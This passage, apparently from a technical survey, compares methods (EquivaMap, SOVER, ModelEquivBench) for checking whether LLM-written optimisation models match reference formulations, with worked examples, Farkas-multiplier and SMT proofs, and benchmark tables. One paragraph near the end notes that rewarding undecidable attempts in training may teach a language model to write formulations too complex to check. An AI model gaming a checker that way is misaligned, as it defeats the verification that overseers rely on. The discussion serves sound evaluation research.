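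Michailidis and colleagues also insert a candidate's plan into the reference model, but their problem statement specifies what the candidate must print. EquivaMap doesn't need this specification, so it can compare models with different variables.

### An integer written in digits

The purchasing model from the UNITS pair, with whole units and a requirement of 107 instead of 100, is

$$\min\; 4x + 6y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + y \ge 107,\;\; x \le 60,\;\; y \le 70,\;\; x, y \ge 0 \text{ and whole}.$$

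A candidate writes both quantities in decimal digits, with four variables $x_1, x_0, y_1, y_0$ that each run from 0 to 9:

$$\min\; 40x_1 + 4x_0 + 60y_1 + 6y_0$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad 10x_1 + x_0 + 10y_1 + y_0 \ge 107,\;\; 10x_1 + x_0 \le 60,\;\; 10y_1 + y_0 \le 70.$$

The right map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_0 \\ y_1 \\ y_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

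The solver returns the digits 6, 0, 4 and 7, which the map turns into 60 units from one supplier and 47 from the other. These total 107 units, stay within both capacities and cost $240 + 282 = 522$ dollars. This cost equals the reference's optimal value, so EquivaMap accepts.

If the language model reverses the digits of $y$ and proposes $y = y_1 + 10y_0$, the translated plan requires 74 units from a supplier who can deliver only 70, so the attempt fails even though the models are equivalent on these data. With a requirement of 104, the same wrong map passes because the optimal plan has $y = 44$, which is unchanged when its digits are reversed. The verdict is then correct, but anyone who keeps the map to translate later plans will order the wrong amounts.

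Two digits also stop being enough if the cheaper supplier's capacity rises to 120. The reference's optimal solution is then to buy all 107 units there, for 428 dollars. The candidate can't represent an order above 99, so its optimal solution is to buy 99 units there and 8 from the other supplier, for 444 dollars. EquivaMap would reject the pair on the new data, but nothing in the original run indicates that this data should be tested.

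### What one translated plan misses

EquivaMap correctly accepts the UNITS pair because it calculates the value of the candidate's plan in dollars, as the reference does, and ignores the candidate's own value in cents. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025), from IBM Research, gives a similar pair of correct formulations.

On the WORKSHOP pair, solving the candidate without the cap gives a plan of 100 desks and no bookshelves. This plan satisfies the reference's cap and earns the optimal 5000 dollars, so EquivaMap accepts the candidate despite its missing constraint. This error occurs even though the language model's map is correct for every plan, because the test never checks a plan with more than 70 bookshelves.

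Evaluating the plan with the reference's objective solves the units problem, but it can accept a wrong formulation that a comparison of optimal values would reject. If a candidate for the 100-unit purchasing problem charges 5 dollars per unit instead of 6 for the second supplier, it still buys 60 and 40 units. Its optimal value is 440 dollars, while the reference's is 480, so comparing the two would reveal the error. EquivaMap doesn't use the candidate's value, and it accepts the candidate because the plan costs 480 dollars under the reference's objective.

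The verdict can also depend on which optimal plan the solver returns. If desks and bookshelves both earn 50 dollars, the candidate without the cap has many optimal plans, from 100 desks to 100 bookshelves. EquivaMap accepts the candidate if the solver returns 100 desks and rejects it if the solver returns 100 bookshelves. The test is based on quasi-Karp equivalence, which requires every optimal plan of the candidate to map to an optimal plan of the reference, so a pass on one plan does not establish even that.

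The trick that makes the purchasing model Quasi-Karp equivalent to the workshop also works with a linear map. Let $a$ be the amount that the purchasing model buys from the cheaper supplier, which is 60 at the optimum, and consider

$$\text{desks} = \tfrac{5}{3}\,a, \qquad \text{bookshelves} = 0.$$

This map turns the optimal purchase into 100 desks, so EquivaMap would accept the pair. If the map may use any coefficients, the same construction works whenever some variable is non-zero in the candidate's optimal plan. EquivaMap is still useful because language models choose maps by what the variables mean and usually do not know the reference's optimal plan. But a capable language model can work out that plan on a problem as small as the workshop.

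Matching variables by meaning also helps with the candidate that confuses desks with bookshelves throughout. A graph matcher accepts this candidate. If a language model matches desks with desks, however, the candidate's plan translates into 100 bookshelves, which exceeds the cap of 70, so EquivaMap correctly rejects it.

### Accepting any success among three attempts

Extra attempts at finding a mapping help with equivalent pairs because they can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. If the language model finds a correct mapping in 80% of independent attempts, at least one of three attempts succeeds in $1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%$ of cases.

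When two formulations describe different problems, each attempt to find a mapping is another chance of a false acceptance. In the candidate that confuses the two products, a language model might match variables by their role in the algebra instead of by name, and so pair desks with bookshelves. That mapping passes the test. If the model makes this match in one attempt out of five, the chance of a false acceptance rises from 20% with one attempt to 49% with three.

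The rule would be sound if step 5 were an exact test, because one correct map is enough to prove equivalence. But step 5 checks only a single plan, so repeated attempts become a search for any map that passes, whether or not it is correct. A majority vote would reduce accidental acceptances but would also discard correct maps that the language model finds only once. It would not help with the WORKSHOP pair, because the obvious map passes every time.

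Bhattacharyya and Baranwal build on EquivaMap's method for finding maps by adding one correction step. They tell the language model that its earlier map failed the equivalence tests and forbid it to return the same one. This is acceptable because a logic solver then checks the new map over the whole feasible set. If the map were tested on only one solution, the same instruction would encourage the language model to try maps until one happened to fit.

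### Equivalent models without a linear map

Some correct candidates fail because no linear map translates their plans. A strictly linear map has no constant term, so it cannot express $x = 1 - z$, which translates between a variable for opening a plant and one for closing it. Allowing a constant term would be an easy fix.

Sometimes a linear map exists in only one direction. Bai and colleagues discuss models that select one of several options. One model has a yes/no variable $q_j$ for each option, while another stores only the number $I$ of the selected option. With options numbered 0, 1 and 2, one of which must be selected, $q_1$ must be 0, 1 and 0 when $I$ is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. No linear function of $I$ gives these values, even with a constant term. The map in the other direction is linear, $I = q_1 + 2q_2$. EquivaMap can therefore translate the plans if the yes/no model is the candidate,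 but it has no generally valid map if the roles are swapped.

In experiments by Robbins and colleagues, EquivaMap rejected all five valid pairs that needed a non-linear map. They had reimplemented it to map whole arrays of variables and used a recent language model, so neither an inability to map arrays nor an outdated model explains the failures. A check that compared optimal values accepted all five pairs.

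EquivaMap correctly judged two valid pairs with rescaled objectives and two pairs of different problems with equal optimal values, while value comparison got all four wrong. Both methods accepted two candidates with decimal digits and three with invalid cuts, which Robbins and colleagues count as different formulations because they fail on other data.

### The EquivaFormulation dataset

To test EquivaMap, Zhai and colleagues built EquivaFormulation by rewriting models from NLP4LP, a benchmark of word problems with trusted formulations. Seven types of rewriting are meant to preserve the problem:

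- renaming the variables and parameters;
- replacing a whole number by its decimal digits;
- adding valid inequalities;
- moving the objective into a constraint;
- adding slack variables;
- replacing variables by linear combinations of new ones;
- rescaling the objective.

Three types produce a different problem. One pairs the original with an unrelated model, another pairs it with an unrelated feasibility problem (a model with no real objective, so any feasible plan solves it), and the third deletes constraints.

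The researchers also shuffled and renamed the parts so that a checker could not succeed by matching names or positions. In one released pair, a variable is renamed $v$ and described as "The total amount of journeys made by cargo planes". A language model has to work out from this description which original variable $v$ corresponds to.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal found errors in the released files. For example, a yes/no variable for whether someone takes calcium supplements is recorded as continuous, with the word "Binary" in the field for array dimensions. A program that used the recorded type would let this variable take fractional values such as 0.5.

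Their evaluation covers 2,178 pairs, of which 1,449 are equivalent and 729 are not. Each type has 243 pairs, except the one with digits, which has 234. They left out valid inequalities because they wanted to study structural equivalence rather than behaviour that depends on the instance or the solver.

### Results by type of rewriting

In Zhai and colleagues' results, comparing optimal values scores 0% on both rescaled objectives and feasibility problems, and 100% on the other equivalent rewritings. The 100% is weak evidence for the method, since those rewritings leave the optimal value unchanged by design and a program that accepted every pair would score the same. The method fails on feasibility problems because they have no real objective, so each model returns the same constant, such as 0, and unrelated models match.

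Bhattacharyya and Baranwal reran EquivaMap with its released code and several recent language models. The table gives the share of pairs that EquivaMap and two structural checks each classified correctly. Canonical accuracy is the share for the check that compares declarations character by character, and the graph test is colour refinement.

| Type of change | Same problem? | Canonical accuracy | Graph test | EquivaMap, rerun |
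|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | yes | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Decimal digits | yes | 25% | 27% | 88% |
| Objective moved into a constraint | yes | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Slack variables | yes | 17% | 21% | 96% |
| Linear combinations | yes | 0% | 21% | 77% |
| Rescaled objective | yes | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Unrelated model | no | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Unrelated feasibility problem | no | 100% | 100% | 98% |
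| Deleted constraints | no | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Canonical accuracy never accepts a different problem, but only because it rejects nearly everything except renamed models. The graph test has the same weakness, and its figures also raise doubts about the implementation. It labels variables with their objective coefficients, so it should reject rescaled objectives, yet it accepts all 243. It also accepts 11 unrelated models and 51 models with slack variables. Either the test ignores some of the numbers in the models, or some rewritings in the dataset changed less than intended.

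EquivaMap performs much more evenly across the types. In total, it wrongly rejected 189 equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 54 non-equivalent ones. The false rejections occur mostly in the types that require exact coefficients. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal attribute the errors to inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous maps. In their correction prompt, they warn against a typical error, writing 10 where the map needs 0.1.

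Rounding can cause a test to fail even when the language model identifies the right relationship between variables. If the reference measures cloth in yards and the candidate measures it in feet, the correct mapping divides the candidate's value by three. If the model writes this as multiplying by 0.333, 300 feet becomes 99.9 yards, which fails a requirement of 100 yards unless the tolerance is large enough to allow the error.

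### Which constraints the dataset deletes

Zhai and colleagues call the type with deleted constraints "loose constraints". They describe the deleted constraints as tight at the optimum, meaning that the optimal plan reaches their limits. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe the deleted constraints in the same type as inactive at the optimum. Only the second description fits the WORKSHOP pair.

The results support the original description for most of the pairs. If the deleted constraints had no effect on the optimum, EquivaMap would accept nearly every pair for which it found the right map. It succeeds on 234 of 243 renamed models, so it should have wrongly accepted a similar share here and scored about 4%. It scored 81% in the rerun, and Zhai and colleagues report 100%. Most of the deletions must therefore have changed the optimal plan or left the candidate with no optimal plan.

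However, the two descriptions are not complete opposites. A tight constraint may be superfluous. For example, adding $x \le 100$ to the workshop model creates a constraint that is tight at 100 desks, but deleting it changes nothing. An inactive constraint can matter if the variables are whole numbers. Maximising a whole number $x$ subject to $2x \le 5$ gives $x = 2$, which leaves one unit of the limit unused, but without the constraint $x$ is unbounded. The researchers may also have used different versions of the data, since the original paper lists only 53 LPs of this type.

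The score of 100% therefore shows that EquivaMap detects a missing constraint when the omission changes the best plan. Comparing optimal values usually detects this too, because a new best plan from a larger feasible set normally has a better value. The score does not cover omissions that leave the optimum unchanged, which Li and Hai found to be common. The 46 pairs that EquivaMap wrongly accepted in the rerun may include such omissions, although they could also reflect accidental maps.

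### Strengthening the test

One possible repair is to also translate the reference's optimal plan into the candidate's variables. This would catch a candidate that forbids the best plan and offers only a worse one, but the original test already does so by comparing values. It does not help with the WORKSHOP pair, since 100 desks and no bookshelves is optimal in both models. It also causes new errors. For example, if the reference loads the two vans with 5 and 8 tonnes and the candidate requires the heavier load to come first, the reference's plan is infeasible in the candidate. A map that swaps the loads only when necessary would solve this, but it is not linear.

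Testing the same map on several data sets is more effective. With the workshop's profits swapped, the candidate recommends 100 bookshelves and fails. The larger supplier capacity exposes the missing third digit, and a price of 3 dollars for the second supplier exposes a candidate in which the language model hard-coded the price as 5. The program should lock the map before loading the new data, because otherwise the language model could fit a different map to each optimum. If the number of cities or products varies, the map must also be a general rule, such as "each leg of the tour corresponds to itself", instead of a list of named variables.

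A third repair is to translate plans that are not optimal. The candidate without the cap allows any plan with $x + y \le 100$, and the plans in 9% of that triangle include more than 70 bookshelves. A program that samples plans uniformly would need about 25 of them to have a 90% chance of finding a violation. Solving the candidate with random objectives is more efficient because the solver returns corners of the feasible set. If all directions are equally likely, 37.5% of the objectives lead to a plan with 100 bookshelves, so five solves give the same 90% chance. For integer models, where finding feasible plans can be hard, a program could reuse the plans that the solver found before it reached the optimum.

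Sampled plans can also reveal a wrong objective. In the reference, buying 60 and 50 units costs 540 dollars and buying 31 and 70 costs 544, so the first plan ranks higher. In the candidate that uses a price of 5 dollars instead of 6, the second plan ranks higher, at 474 dollars against 490. Comparing how the two models rank translated plans exposes this error without rejecting a candidate that only changes dollars to cents.

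Checking non-optimal plans can also cause false rejections. For example, an objective may put a positive cost on the product of two yes/no variables $a$ and $b$. The reference represents this product by a variable $w$ with $w \le a$, $w \le b$ and $w \ge a + b - 1$. A modeller can omit the first two constraints, because minimising the cost already keeps $w$ as low as possible. The simplification is sound, but the candidate then allows the wasteful plan $a = b = 0$ and $w = 1$, which the reference forbids.

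The table compares the repairs on four pairs, using the natural linear map where one exists. The first row gives the right verdicts for models that people will reuse on new data.

| Test | WORKSHOP | Heavier van first | Product with one constraint | Two-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| One optimum, candidate to reference | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
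| One optimum in each direction | accepts | may reject | accepts | rejects, as extracting digits is not linear |
| Optima on several well-chosen data sets | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Sampled candidate plans, original data | rejects if a sample breaks the cap | accepts | rejects if a sample has a wasteful $w$ | accepts |

Testing on several data sets gives the right verdict on all four pairs because it separates two kinds of omission that look identical on one instance. The simplified product model remains correct for every positive cost, while the workshop model is wrong without its cap once bookshelves become more profitable. The test works only if the data expose the fault, and varying the profits by 10% would not reveal the missing cap.

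If the map is known and the data are fixed, a program can compare the feasible sets by solving one optimisation problem per constraint instead of sampling. Solving the problem for the workshop's cap finds the plan with 100 bookshelves.

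## Proving agreement with exact arithmetic and logic solvers

A solver can search for a plan that one model allows and the other forbids. Finding none doesn't prove that the models agree, because the solver works with rounded numbers and small tolerances. For linear programs, a short calculation in exact arithmetic can prove that every plan one model allows satisfies a given constraint of the other. Models with whole-number variables often need a logic solver, which searches for a plan on which the models disagree and can prove that none exists.

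### Adding up constraints

Suppose a reference contains $x + 2y \le 3$ and $x \le 1.5$, and a candidate contains both of these and also $2x + 2y \le 4.5$. Adding the two original constraints gives

$$(x + 2y) + x \le 3 + 1.5, \quad\text{which is}\quad 2x + 2y \le 4.5.$$

Every plan that satisfies the reference therefore satisfies the extra constraint, so the two models allow the same plans. The whole proof is a multiplier of 1 for each of the two original constraints.

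In general, let $Gx \le h$ be the constraints of one model and $a^\top x \le b$ a constraint of the other. The proof needs multipliers $\mu \ge 0$ such that

$$G^\top \mu = a \quad\text{and}\quad h^\top \mu \le b.$$

Every $x$ that the first model allows then satisfies $a^\top x = \mu^\top G x \le \mu^\top h \le b$. An inequality's multiplier cannot be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality, but an equation's multiplier may have either sign. These numbers are called Farkas multipliers, after the mathematician Gyula Farkas, whose lemma guarantees that they exist whenever the first model has a feasible plan and the constraint follows from that model. An LP solver can find them, and anyone can then check them by multiplying and adding. To prove that two LPs have the same feasible set, a program needs one list of multipliers for each constraint of either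 model.

A single point that satisfies a formulation but violates a constraint proves that the constraint does not follow from the formulation. In the WORKSHOP pair, every constraint of the candidate also appears in the reference, so every plan that satisfies the reference also satisfies the candidate. In the other direction, adding $x + y \le 100$ and $-x \le 0$ proves that the candidate allows at most 100 bookshelves. No multipliers can lower this bound to the reference's cap of 70, because the candidate allows the plan with 0 desks and 100 bookshelves.

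These proofs require exact fractions, since a tolerance would allow small violations. Zhu and Xu, whose evaluator ModelEquivBench uses Farkas multipliers, convert every decimal in the exported model file to a fraction. This makes the proof exact for the file but cannot undo earlier rounding. If the reference contains $x \le 3y$ and the candidate's code divides by three, the file may contain $0.3333333333333333\,x \le y$. This allows $x$ to exceed $3y$ by a tiny amount, so an exact checker would report the two constraints as different.

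### Cuts that hold only for whole numbers

Suppose $x$ and $y$ in the first example must be whole numbers. Halving $2x + 2y \le 4.5$ gives $x + y \le 2.25$, and since $x + y$ is a whole number, it can be at most 2. The cut $x + y \le 2$ therefore removes no solution, but Farkas multipliers cannot prove this. Any constraint derived by adding multiples of the original constraints also holds at every fractional point that satisfies them, and the cut fails at one of those points, $x = 1.5$ and $y = 0.75$.

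The same happens with the cut $a + b + c \le 1$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are yes/no variables and no two can both equal 1. Multiplying each of the three pairwise constraints by one half and adding them proves $a + b + c \le 1.5$. No other multipliers give a tighter bound, because the fractional point with all three variables at one half satisfies the pairwise constraints and has a sum of 1.5.

One way around this is to allow rounding as a proof step, such as rounding 2.25 down to 2. For bounded models with only whole-number variables, repeated adding and rounding eventually proves every valid cut, but it can take an enormous number of steps. Another way is to check every assignment, which Zhu and Xu's program does for models with only yes/no variables. For general whole-number variables, the program does not support containment proofs and abstains.

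### Searching for a counterexample

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, a type of logic solver, can also handle whole numbers. Given a formula that combines arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not", an SMT solver searches for values that make it true. It returns those values, reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, or stops without an answer. To prove that a statement always holds, a program has the solver search for values that make the statement false. If the solver reports that no such values exist, the statement is proved. Any values it returns are a counterexample.

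For the cut on three yes/no variables, the program asks for values of 0 or 1 such that

$$a + b \le 1, \quad b + c \le 1, \quad a + c \le 1, \quad a + b + c \ge 2.$$

If $a = 1$, $b$ and $c$ must both be 0, so the sum is 1. If $a = 0$, the sum is $b + c$, which is at most 1. Both cases contradict the last condition, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the cut is valid.

An early use of this method in automated modelling was to remove duplicates. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* describes a search that builds a formulation in stages, starting with the variables and then adding the objective, the equations and the inequalities. At each stage GPT-4 proposes ten versions, many of which differ only trivially, such as $2x + 3y$ and $3y + 2x$. An SMT solver compares the versions in pairs, and the search keeps one version from each group that the solver proves equivalent.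 The solver can only compare versions that use the same variables, so a language model groups the proposals for the variables. On average, about 20% of the proposals survived this pruning.

The test for objectives requires equal values at every point, so it would keep the two objectives of the UNITS pair as separate versions. The search also keeps both versions when the solver cannot decide whether they are equivalent. This is sensible for pruning, where a missed duplicate only wastes some time, but a checker that treated every undecided pair as different would reject correct models.

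### SOVER's two queries

SOVER, the checker built by Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, applies the same idea to whole formulations. A language model (GPT-5.4-mini in their experiments) proposes how the variables and parameters of the two models correspond. The program rewrites the candidate in the reference's variables and sends two queries to Z3, a widely used SMT solver:

1. Is there a point that satisfies the constraints of one model but not those of the other?
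2. Are there two feasible points that the two objectives rank differently?

If neither query has a solution, the models have the same feasible set and rank all plans the same way, so they have the same optimal plans. If a query has a solution, SOVER reports a mismatch, and if Z3 cannot decide, it reports "inconclusive". Each call to Z3 has a limit of 10 seconds.

For the WORKSHOP pair, the first query has many solutions, including the plan with 0 desks and 100 bookshelves, so SOVER rejects the candidate without running the second query. The first query does not use the profits, so SOVER would reject the candidate whether or not the missing cap affects the best plan.

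The UNITS pair has identical constraints, so the first query has no solution. A solution to the second query would need two purchases, one of which costs no more than the other in dollars but costs more in cents, or the reverse. This is impossible because every cost in cents is exactly 100 times the cost in dollars. Neither query has a solution, so SOVER accepts the pair.

The second query also detects a candidate that converts only one price to cents and minimises $400x + 6y$. In the reference, buying 60 and 40 units costs 480 dollars, and buying 30 and 70 costs 540 dollars. The faulty objective reverses this order, with values of 24,240 and 12,420.

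Slack variables need special treatment because the reference has no counterpart for them. SOVER checks whether some value of the slack makes a point feasible, instead of requiring a particular value. For $x + 2y + s = 5$ with $s \ge 0$, such a value exists exactly when $x + 2y \le 5$.

The queries can also contain symbols in place of data. In one of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's examples, a firm must produce exactly $d$ units at two facilities with unit costs $c_A$ and $c_B$. Instead of the two quantities $x_A$ and $x_B$, a rewritten model uses their sum $s$ and their difference $r = x_A - x_B$. The cost becomes

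$$\tfrac{c_A + c_B}{2}\,s + \tfrac{c_A - c_B}{2}\,r,$$

which equals $c_A x_A + c_B x_B$ whatever the costs are. A symbolic proof covers all of these costs together, while a numerical test would cover one pair at a time. However, multiplying an unknown cost by an unknown quantity makes the arithmetic non-linear, and logic solvers cannot always decide such formulas.

SOVER also fixes the size of the model before it runs the queries, by writing out every indexed variable and constraint, so a proof for a travelling-salesman model with five cities does not cover one with three. EvoCut's faulty constraint for that problem, which fails only with three cities, would pass if SOVER wrote out a larger model. Covering every size requires a more general proof, of the kind a proof assistant can check.

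### What SOVER's tests covered

On EquivaFormulation, SOVER classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs correctly (99.8%), compared with 1,935 for the rerun of EquivaMap. It improved most over EquivaMap on linear combinations of variables, where it got all 243 pairs right, and on rescaled objectives, where it got 242 right.

SOVER made five errors. It wrongly rejected two models with slack variables and one with a rescaled objective, and it wrongly accepted two models with deleted constraints. If the formulas describe the two models correctly, Z3 cannot prove that different feasible sets are equal. So for the two wrong acceptances, either the map or the formulas contained an error, or the remaining constraints already implied the deleted ones. In the last case, SOVER would be right and the dataset's label would be wrong.

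Z3 took an average of 0.03 seconds per pair. The whole procedure took 7.07 seconds, almost all of it for the language model's work on the maps. EquivaMap took 2.60 seconds. These models are small, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables and constraints. Z3 also calculates with exact numbers of unlimited length, which avoids rounding errors but makes it impractical for large linear programs.

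The experiment left out EquivaFormulation's valid inequalities, although the first query is well suited to proving that a cut removes no whole-number solution. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal also ran SOVER on FormulationBench, the collection by Robbins and colleagues, which includes cuts that EvoCut proposed. SOVER was right in 111 of 116 tests (95.7%) on the version of 12 July 2026. The published breakdown does not separate cuts from other rewritings, so it is unclear how many of the five errors involved cuts.

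The paper does not mention symmetry breaking, which SOVER's definition of equivalence rules out. For the two identical vans, the first query finds a plan that puts the heavier load in the second van. Only the reference allows this plan, so SOVER would reject a sound rewriting. More time or a better solver would not help, because the two feasible sets do differ.

A mismatch also rules out only the map that SOVER used, and the models may still be equivalent under another. SOVER's linear maps, like EquivaMap's, have no constant term, so they cannot express $x = 1 - z$, where $x = 1$ means a plant is open and $z = 1$ means it is closed. With $x = z$, the first query would usually find a counterexample even though the models are equivalent. An acceptance is still a proof under the stated map.

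### Proofs up to a tolerance

Some correct rewritings turn a linear model into a non-linear one. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe two cylindrical water tanks with heights of 3 and 4 metres. One model chooses their volumes $V_A$ and $V_B$, and the other their radii, with

$$V_A = 3\pi r_A^2, \qquad V_B = 4\pi r_B^2.$$

SOVER uses another solver, dReal, for models of this sort, which may also contain exponentials or logarithms. No program can decide every formula with such functions exactly, so dReal works to a chosen tolerance $\delta$. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the formula has no solution. Otherwise it reports only that a slightly relaxed version of the formula may have one.

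This makes boundaries difficult to compare. Two models that both require $V_A \le 60$ have no point of disagreement, but a relaxed query can report one just beside 60. SOVER therefore searches only for violations larger than $10^{-3}$, with $\delta$ set to $10^{-5}$. A pass means that no violation exceeds this margin, and that the optimal plan of either model comes within $10^{-3}$ of the best value in the other. If the volumes are in cubic metres, the margin is one litre. Its physical size depends on the units, so a user should choose it to suit the problem.

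The program must also check that the map reaches every feasible plan. Suppose a candidate replaces a share between 0 and 1 with $\tanh^2 u$ and limits $u$ to between −1 and 1. Every $u$ gives a valid share, but none gives a share above about 0.58. Checking only that translated plans are feasible would miss this gap. SOVER avoids this by also checking whether each plan in the reference has a counterpart in the candidate that maps close to it.

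To test this part, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal built NLEquiv-150, which has 100 equivalent non-linear pairs and 50 that differ in a subtle way, such as a changed coefficient or a missing constraint. SOVER classified 149 correctly. The language model found the intended map for 99 of the equivalent pairs, and dReal certified all 99. Its map for the remaining pair was incomplete.

SOVER also rejected all 50 non-equivalent pairs, but this is weaker evidence because a wrong map usually leads to a rejection too. The map was wrong in one of the 50 cases. A possible violation reported by dReal also does not prove that the models differ. The same researchers built the checker and the benchmark, and they ran no competing method on the benchmark.

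### ModelEquivBench and its profile

ModelEquivBench does not combine its findings into one verdict. Zhu and Xu report seven separate entries for each pair, labelled E0 to E6.

| Entry | Question | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Does the candidate's code run and export a readable model? | a record that others can rerun |
| E1 | Is there an admissible map between the variables? | the map itself |
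| E2 | Are the feasible sets equal under a map that keeps the number of variables? | Farkas multipliers in both directions, or a check of every yes/no assignment |
| E3 | Are they equal once the candidate's extra variables are dropped? | multipliers, and a rule that rebuilds the extra variables |
| E4 | Do the objectives rank plans the same way? | one objective is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant |
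| E5 | Are the optimal values equal? | for an LP, a plan and a proof that no plan does better |
| E6 | Do the optimal plans match one to one? | an invertible map that preserves them |

The two running pairs get almost opposite profiles, since the WORKSHOP pair differs only in its feasible sets and the UNITS pair only in its optimal values. For the WORKSHOP pair, the multiplier 50 on the limit on machine hours proves that the optimal values agree:

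$$50x + 30y \le 50(x + y) \le 5000.$$

The plan of 100 desks reaches this bound in both models. A user who plans to reuse the model on new data could require a yes for both E2 and E4. The UNITS pair correctly passes this test and the WORKSHOP pair correctly fails it.

The program does not use the same type of proof for optimal values when variables must be whole numbers. For example, suppose one model maximises a whole number $x$ subject to $2x \le 5$, and the other maximises it subject to $x \le 2$. The relaxations, which allow fractions, have optimal values of 2.5 and 2, but both models have an optimum of 2. For small models with only yes/no variables, the program can check every assignment instead.

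The program searches for maps without using a language model. It matches variables by name, by order and by coefficient pattern. If all variables are binary, it also tries swapping 0 and 1, and if the candidate has extra variables, it looks for a map that drops them. If it finds no admissible map, E1 is "unknown" rather than "no", because the search may have missed one.

For the feasible sets, too, the program can answer yes once it finds one map that makes them equal. To answer no, it needs a separating point for every map in a complete list, and it can guarantee that the list is complete only for models with at most seven variables, none of them yes/no. The workshop model has two continuous variables, so it has only two possible orderings, and the plan with 100 bookshelves rules out both.

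Each undecided entry also has a label that gives the reason. "Unknown" means that the search ended without evidence either way. Separate labels mark a search that ran out of time and a model outside the program's scope, such as one with a quadratic objective. "Not applicable" means that the question makes no sense for the pair, for example when E3 concerns extra variables and the candidate has none. "Absent" means that an earlier step failed, so the program never reached the question. The remedy depends on the reason, since a longer time limit might settle a search that ran out of time but will not help with a quadratic objective.

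### Results for three language models

Zhu and Xu selected their 173 problems by looking only at the reference models, of which 112 are LPs, 29 have only binary variables and 32 have general integer variables. The language models had one attempt at each wording. The program had a total of 120 seconds to run E1 to E6 on each pair.

| Result, out of 346 attempts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
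|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Map found | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Feasible sets compared (E2), share of attempts with a map | 114 (41.2%) | 45 (34.6%) | 87 (53.0%) |
| – proved equal | 108 | 41 | 84 |
| – proved different | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Optimal values proved equal | 107 | 36 | 79 |
| Optimal values proved different | 42 | 31 | 22 |
| Optimal plans proved to match | 70 | 16 | 58 |
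| Readable, but provably different in some respect | 49 | 35 | 25 |
| Ran out of time on at least one entry | 70 | 35 | 39 |

Sonnet's low number of readable models is weak evidence of its modelling skill. The prompt required a single program that exports a model file, and 181 of Sonnet's answers failed at this stage, while nine more requests timed out. When a model was readable, the checking program found a map for about 83% of attempts from each language model.

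The percentages for E2 exclude attempts without a map. Of all 346 attempts, the program compared the feasible sets in 33% for GPT-5.4, 13% for Sonnet and 25% for Qwen. About a quarter of the pairs with a map reached the time limit, even though these are textbook problems. Trying many maps with exact arithmetic takes much longer than a single pair of Z3 queries.

The program never reached a decision on E3. In seven attempts it found a map that dropped the candidate's extra variables, but it could not complete any of the proofs. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how well the method handles slack and auxiliary variables in practice, although the method's mathematics covers simple cases.

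Of the 109 attempts with a proven difference, 95 differed in optimal value, 13 in feasible set and one in ranking. Comparing optimal values can find most of the 95 without a proof. The 233 proofs of equal feasible sets are more distinctive, because comparing optimal values cannot establish that feasible sets are equal.

Zhu and Xu found no case where comparing optimal values accepted a pair of formulations with provably different feasible sets. This is weak evidence that value comparison is reliable, because the program proved a difference in feasible sets only 13 times, and zero errors in 13 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%. Of the errors Li and Hai planted, 24% left the optimal value correct, so comparing values would miss them.

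### Soundness and coverage

A checker is sound if every verdict it gives is correct, and its coverage is the share of pairs on which it gives one. ModelEquivBench leaves many pairs undecided to stay sound. SOVER nearly always reaches a verdict, partly because it counts a failed map as a difference between the models. This led to only three false rejections on EquivaFormulation, where the rewritings follow a few known patterns. The same policy could cause many false rejections when candidates are written freely. Zhu and Xu's program found no map for about 17% of the readable models, which doesn't show that all of them are wrong.

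Low coverage makes it hard to use the results as a score. At least 108 of GPT-5.4's 346 attempts (31%) have the reference's feasible set. Twelve attempts produced no readable model, and six have a provably different feasible set. The other 220 are undecided, so the number that match could be as high as 328 (95%). Counting the undecided attempts as wrong would give a precise score, but it would mainly measure the checker's limits.

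In training, any fixed treatment of attempts that the checker cannot decide creates an incentive. Rewarding them may teach the language model to write formulations that are too complicated to check, while counting them as failures may teach it to imitate the reference's style and avoid sound reformulations. Leaving them out of the update avoids rewarding or penalising them directly, but the language model then learns only from problems that the checker can decide.

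The two systems also produce different evidence. Zhu and Xu's program gives Farkas multipliers or a separating point, which anyone can recheck with simple arithmetic. The program rechecks them itself in a separate step before it reports a result, and all 731 pieces of evidence from the three runs passed. SOVER stores its formulas, the solver's answers and any counterexamples. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check by hand, so a user would have to trust Z3 or run the formulas through another solver.

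### What the proofs take for granted

Neither system proves that the map matches the right quantities. If the map pairs desks with bookshelves, every proof is valid for the candidate that confuses the two throughout, even though that candidate is wrong.

ModelEquivBench would probably accept this candidate, because it matches variables by their coefficients as well as by name and needs only one map that works. SOVER's language model reads the variable descriptions and would probably start with the correct pairing. But when the candidate is wrong, the correction step forbids repeating the first map, which pushes the language model from the correct map towards one that hides the error.

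The parameter maps carry a similar risk. SOVER's prompt states that parameters almost always correspond one to one with a factor of exactly 1. This assumption may suit EquivaFormulation, but it could mislead the language model when a candidate stores machine time in minutes and the reference stores it in hours.

The step from code to formulas is also unproved. SOVER strips the solver's commands from the text of a program and uses text patterns to recognise slack and auxiliary variables. If the patterns miss a slack variable, SOVER may reject a correct model. If they classify a real decision as an auxiliary variable, SOVER may ignore a restriction on that decision and accept a wrong model. ModelEquivBench instead runs the candidate's code and reads the file the solver exports. This avoids interpreting the code as text, but the proof then holds only for one set of data.

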